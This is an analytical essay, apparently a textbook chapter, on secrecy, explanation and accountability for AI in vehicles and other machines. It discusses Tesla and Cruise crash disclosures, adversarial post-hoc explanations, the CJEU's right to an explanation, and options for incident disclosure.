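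Trade secrets are the usual reason for such deletions. A competitor could save years of work by learning how a detector was trained, and a company that expects to lose that advantage may invest less. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, is commercially valuable because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Applying this definition to a list of the people a detector missed would stretch a protection for know-how to cover embarrassing failures, though a supplier might argue that the list qualifies because customers who saw it might go elsewhere.

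The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the crash reports it receives, but lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. In the 2025 data, Tesla withheld the narratives for its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo's were readable. Readers could still find the car's speed and any injuries in Tesla's reports, but not the company's description of what the car did. Waymo's practice makes it harder to argue that a short crash description would give away valuable technology.

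Security is another reason for secrecy. Somebody who knew that the forklift's detector relied on yellow floor markings could defeat it with tape. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* compares such secrecy to "security by obscurity", which gives limited protection because people can learn a lot about a model by trying it out. It recommends models that depend, where possible, on features causally linked to the outcome. Secrecy may last longer for a truck than for a website because an attacker has to get hold of a truck first. It is also a reasonable temporary measure while the supplier repairs the detector.

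Privacy also matters, particularly in a case like Cruise's. The injured woman might want a court to see the video but not want strangers to watch it online. Blurring her face or showing the recording only to investigators would protect her privacy, but leaving the dragging out of a written report did not.

Companies also fear liability. If an engineer writes that the detector misses people in dim light, a lawyer can later show a jury that the company knew. Protecting companies from this would defeat much of the purpose of accountability, but if frank memos are always used as evidence, engineers may stop writing them, and the next fault will be harder to find. One compromise is the US rule that keeps National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports out of lawsuits for damages, while the facts behind them remain available to both sides.

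### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case involved both fear of liability and a dispute about data. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Autopilot system was on, and he was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

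The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a Tesla crash said that the car had sent the company a record of the crash within minutes, and that Tesla later told them it did not have the record. Their specialist recovered data from the car's computer, which they used to reconstruct what the software had detected. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. A driver or family without lawyers who could pay for a specialist would probably have had to accept Tesla's first answer.

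In August 2025 the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, Marquette Law School reported. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the court to set the verdict aside, order a new trial or amend the judgment. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla was expected to appeal, so the award could still change.

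Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs were willing to settle for $60 million but Tesla refused, and that many similar cases against the company had been dismissed or settled before trial. If Tesla had agreed, much of the evidence about Autopilot might never have come out in open court. The public learned about the missing record because the two sides did not settle, which is not a dependable way to inform other drivers.

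### Choosing among explanations

Tesla and the plaintiffs argued over whether a record existed. Even when both sides have the same record and model, the company may be able to choose an explanation that suits it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, in which the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which their interests conflict. An engineer debugging a detector for a colleague is in a cooperative situation. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue is in an adversarial one, and so is the forklift's supplier when the injured worker's lawyer asks for an explanation.

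Their argument concerns post hoc explanations of single decisions. For a complicated model, they say, no unique true reason exists for a decision, so many explanations can fit it. The provider can influence the result through several choices:

| Choice | What Bordt and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Explanation method | Four methods gave markedly different accounts of how 12 inputs affected the same prediction about the same person |
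| Settings of the method | Counterfactual methods, for example, depend on how the provider measures whether two cases are "close" |
| Model | Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed |
| Reference data | In a constructed example, a different comparison group moved almost all of the influence from one input to another |

Researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a credit dataset with 20 inputs. A bank could tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, and not mention another counterfactual that pointed to discrimination.

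The invented scores for the forklift's detector show how this can happen without a false statement. The colleague, partly hidden and in poor light, scored 0.42. A person in clear view in the same light would have scored 0.80, and the boxes account for all of that difference. A person equally hidden but in good light would have scored 0.55, and the light accounts for all of that difference. A supplier that had advertised its detector for dim warehouses would have an obvious reason to prefer the first comparison.

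To check a company's explanation, an outside examiner must at least be able to run the model on chosen cases. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanation and test the model directly for the behaviour that causes concern. Access to the source code and training data would rule out crude manipulation, but would not reveal which of several plausible explanations is correct. They conclude that if society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, it must forbid black-box models for that use.

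The argument is strong when a company picks its own explanation after a dispute has begun, but weaker when somebody else has fixed the form of the explanation. A regulator could specify the method, its settings and the comparison images before any accident, much as accounting rules set how companies value their stock. No way of valuing stock is uniquely correct, but a company that has to use the same one every year cannot switch to whichever makes its latest results look best. Bordt and colleagues could answer that the company still chooses the model, which also affects the explanation and is much harder to standardise.

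Physical systems also offer a check that is unavailable in their experiments, which all use tables of data, mostly about people. If the supplier says the truck would have stopped with the lamp on, somebody can repair the lamp, put a dummy behind the boxes and see whether the truck stops. This test would expose a false claim, though it would not settle whether to blame the lamp or the detection threshold.

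Bordt and colleagues' advice to ignore the company's explanation seems too strong for cyber-physical systems. An examiner can easily test a loan model on thousands of invented applicants, but testing a car's AI requires realistic scenes, and there are far too many to try them all. Even a self-serving explanation may therefore help the examiner decide where to start. Explanations that engineers produced for their own debugging are likely to be more useful, because the engineers had less reason to mislead anyone. Bordt and colleagues do consider post hoc methods useful in cooperative work.

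They also accept that a provider has more reason to be truthful in a long relationship than in a single exchange. That should give vehicle manufacturers, who will need their regulators' trust again, more reason to be truthful than lenders have with loan applicants. But Cruise's continuing relationships with three regulators did not prevent the omissions.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A company can also refuse outright to explain its system by arguing that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) restricted this defence in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

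An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked for the reasons, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. A court disagreed in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the agency had already done enough.

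In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a person in this position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from meeting it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

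The company cannot decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs the customer's right of access. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule when it would compromise a business secret, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found this incompatible with the GDPR. The decision also binds courts in other member states that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

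Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR created no general right to an explanation. The court has since confirmed such a right for a particular class of automated decisions. But the court's suggestion of explaining how different personal data would have changed the result calls for a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 versions of these per person. The requirement to describe what the company actually did should help here. Dun & Bradstreet's first explanation would probably have failed that requirement, because the score it disclosed did not match the refusal.

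The right is narrower than it may sound. It applies to decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on somebody. Applied to physical systems, that probably gives the following results, though no court has ruled on these examples:

| Situation | Does the right apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Software suspends a forklift driver because of data from the truck | Probably |
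| A manager suspends the driver after reading the software's rating | Possibly, if the manager relied heavily on the rating |
| An insulin pump sets a patient's dose from glucose readings | Arguably, though it may be unclear which company controls the data |
| The truck fails to detect a colleague | Probably not, because it made no assessment of the colleague as an individual |

The court's way of handling secrets is easier to apply to machines than the right itself. Disputed material can go to a neutral body whether or not the case concerns a credit score, and the new Product Liability Directive also lets courts protect secrets while ordering disclosure. But a machine is harder for the neutral body to assess. Even for the credit score, the expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and other people's scores from the six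 months before and after hers. For the forklift, an expert would need a working copy of the detector, the recorded images, and results for other people in similar light, because the network's weights alone would not be enough.

### The person nearest the machine

When outsiders cannot see inside a system, they can still see its operator, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) describes operators being held formally responsible even though their workflow, tools and employers leave them little real control.

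The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. The prosecutor who reviewed Uber's role found no basis for criminal liability, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, but she had not chosen to withhold braking for a second or to switch off the Volvo's own emergency brake. In the Benavides case, the jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to a driver who was looking for his phone, which does not seem obviously unfair. But the jury needed evidence about how Tesla had designed and sold Autopilot to assign the company the other third.

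Explanations could make an operator's position worse. Suppose a forklift's display warns "May miss people in this light". After a collision, the employer's lawyer can use a log of the warning to argue that the driver knew about the danger. Responsibility often depends on what somebody knew, so a warning can shift part of the blame from the company that left the weakness in place to the worker who was told about it. But the same warning may have appeared 50 times a shift, almost always with nobody in the way. A recorder that saves only the last few seconds would omit the earlier warnings that had taught the driver to ignore it.

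A truck display that read "Detection normal" just before the collision would be valuable evidence for the driver, who would otherwise have only their own account to offer.

Whether it is fair to hold operators responsible for what an explanation told them depends on what they could have done with it. The driver needs enough time to react, training in what the message means, and permission to slow down. If the warehouse installs the display but keeps the same delivery targets, the driver is told about the risk but has no practical way to reduce it. In the experiments with drone operators, fuller displays did not make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations, so a court should be slow to assume that an operator who could see a system's reasons could also have spotted its mistake.

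Under EU product liability law, the maker of a defective truck cannot use the driver's carelessness to reduce the injured colleague's compensation, but the law does not protect the driver from dismissal or prosecution.

### When a public body runs the system

Travellers who distrust a border control system cannot choose another, as they could with a taxi company. Niazi and colleagues apply the idea of a cyber-physical system to public bodies that sense people, infer something about them and intervene, for instance by refusing them entry. In a welfare system that checks identity biometrically, a failed match can deny benefits to somebody legally entitled to them. Such a system needs a fallback procedure, a way to review the refusal and a record of what happened.

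One proposal is for agencies to build a 3R ("Risk–Rights–Rules") assurance case. Like a safety case, it supports a claim with evidence, but the claim might be that people can effectively contest a refusal. The evidence could include error rates for different demographic groups, logs and the results of attempts to break the system. The agency also has to name the points in the process where it will enforce each limit.

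Under the framework, a system may run only if it respects legal rights. For live face recognition, for example, the rules must specify where the police may place cameras and whom they may put on a watchlist. A more accurate model would not make up for missing rules on either point.

A public body often buys its system from a company, so it may owe citizens an explanation that only the supplier can give. Niazi and colleagues therefore include audit rights in the procurement contract. A public body is most likely to get those rights before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. A city buying software for its traffic lights could demand access to the logs and permission for an outside engineer to test the software after an accident. It could then publish the engineer's findings without publishing the source code.

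Publishing everything by default may be unlawful in the EU. According to Sanchez-Graells's *New CJEU case law against excessive disclosure*, the Court of Justice in Antea Polska rejected national rules that would make public every part of a company's bid except its trade secrets. The public buyer has to consider case by case whether disclosure could distort competition. The court has now rejected both automatic disclosure for bids and automatic secrecy for credit scores, so officials and judges have to make many individual decisions.

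The 3R assurance case is still a proposal. An agency that has already paid for a system and announced it publicly could be as biased in writing an assurance case as a company is in writing a safety case.

### Four ways to disclose

| Approach | Who sees the details | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential access | The regulator | The company has less reason to hold back secrets | Outsiders cannot check the regulator's work |
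| Independent investigation | Investigators, who publish their findings | The company does not choose the explanation | Slow, and practical for only a few accidents |
| Tiered disclosure | Different groups, in different amounts | Each group can get what it needs | The versions may give conflicting impressions |
| Public incident database | Everybody, in limited detail | Outsiders can look for patterns | It depends on what companies report |

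Confidential access works best when the regulator can ask for information regularly. Under its agreement with NHTSA, Cruise had to report every 90 days on software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its safety. It also had to improve its procedures so that crash reports described the automated system's role. But the regulator needs time and expertise to use what it receives. NHTSA had the Cruise video early, which shows that access alone does not correct a bad report. Outsiders may also learn nothing, as when Tesla marked its entire reply about the Cybercab confidential.

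An investigation's independence depends on who appoints the investigators and who decides what to publish. Quinn Emanuel was thorough and criticised Cruise harshly, but Cruise hired the firm and controlled the release of its report. The NTSB answers to no manufacturer, and it criticised Uber and the state of Arizona as well as the operator in its report on the Tempe crash. But the NTSB's investigation took far too long for a regulator to wait for its findings before deciding whether the cars should keep driving.

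Tiered disclosure can protect secrets while still informing the injured person. EU law offers a model in its rules for trade secret lawsuits, which let a judge restrict secret documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. In the forklift case, the colleague's expert could examine the detector under a duty of confidentiality, while the public received a plain description of the accident. Somebody would have to compare the two versions, because the shorter one can mislead. Cruise in effect gave its fullest evidence to NHTSA and a shorter video to journalists, and the video gave a false picture. A public summary can leave out the software's design, but it has to include anything that would change a reader's view of what happened.

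Among the cases here, California has gone furthest in making data on driverless taxis public. In November 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission began requiring detailed reports of collisions and other incidents on individual trips, including citations and taxis getting stuck (CPUC, 2024). The commission publishes quarterly data on its website and says companies reported more than two million driverless miles for the three months to May 2024.

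Raw incident counts can mislead because they ignore mileage. A company with 10 incidents in two million miles looks worse in a simple list than one with 4 incidents in 200,000 miles, but its rate is 5 per million miles, compared with 20 for the other. A company that reports every minor problem will also look worse than one that reports only what it cannot hide. Regulators can discourage under-reporting by comparing reports with a sample of the vehicles' logs and by penalising omissions more heavily than the incidents themselves.

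A similar register for warehouse machines could record the truck's model, its software version, the lighting in the aisle and whether the brake came on. The injured colleague and the manufacturer could still keep the settlement amount private, but they could not agree to leave the missed detection out of the register.
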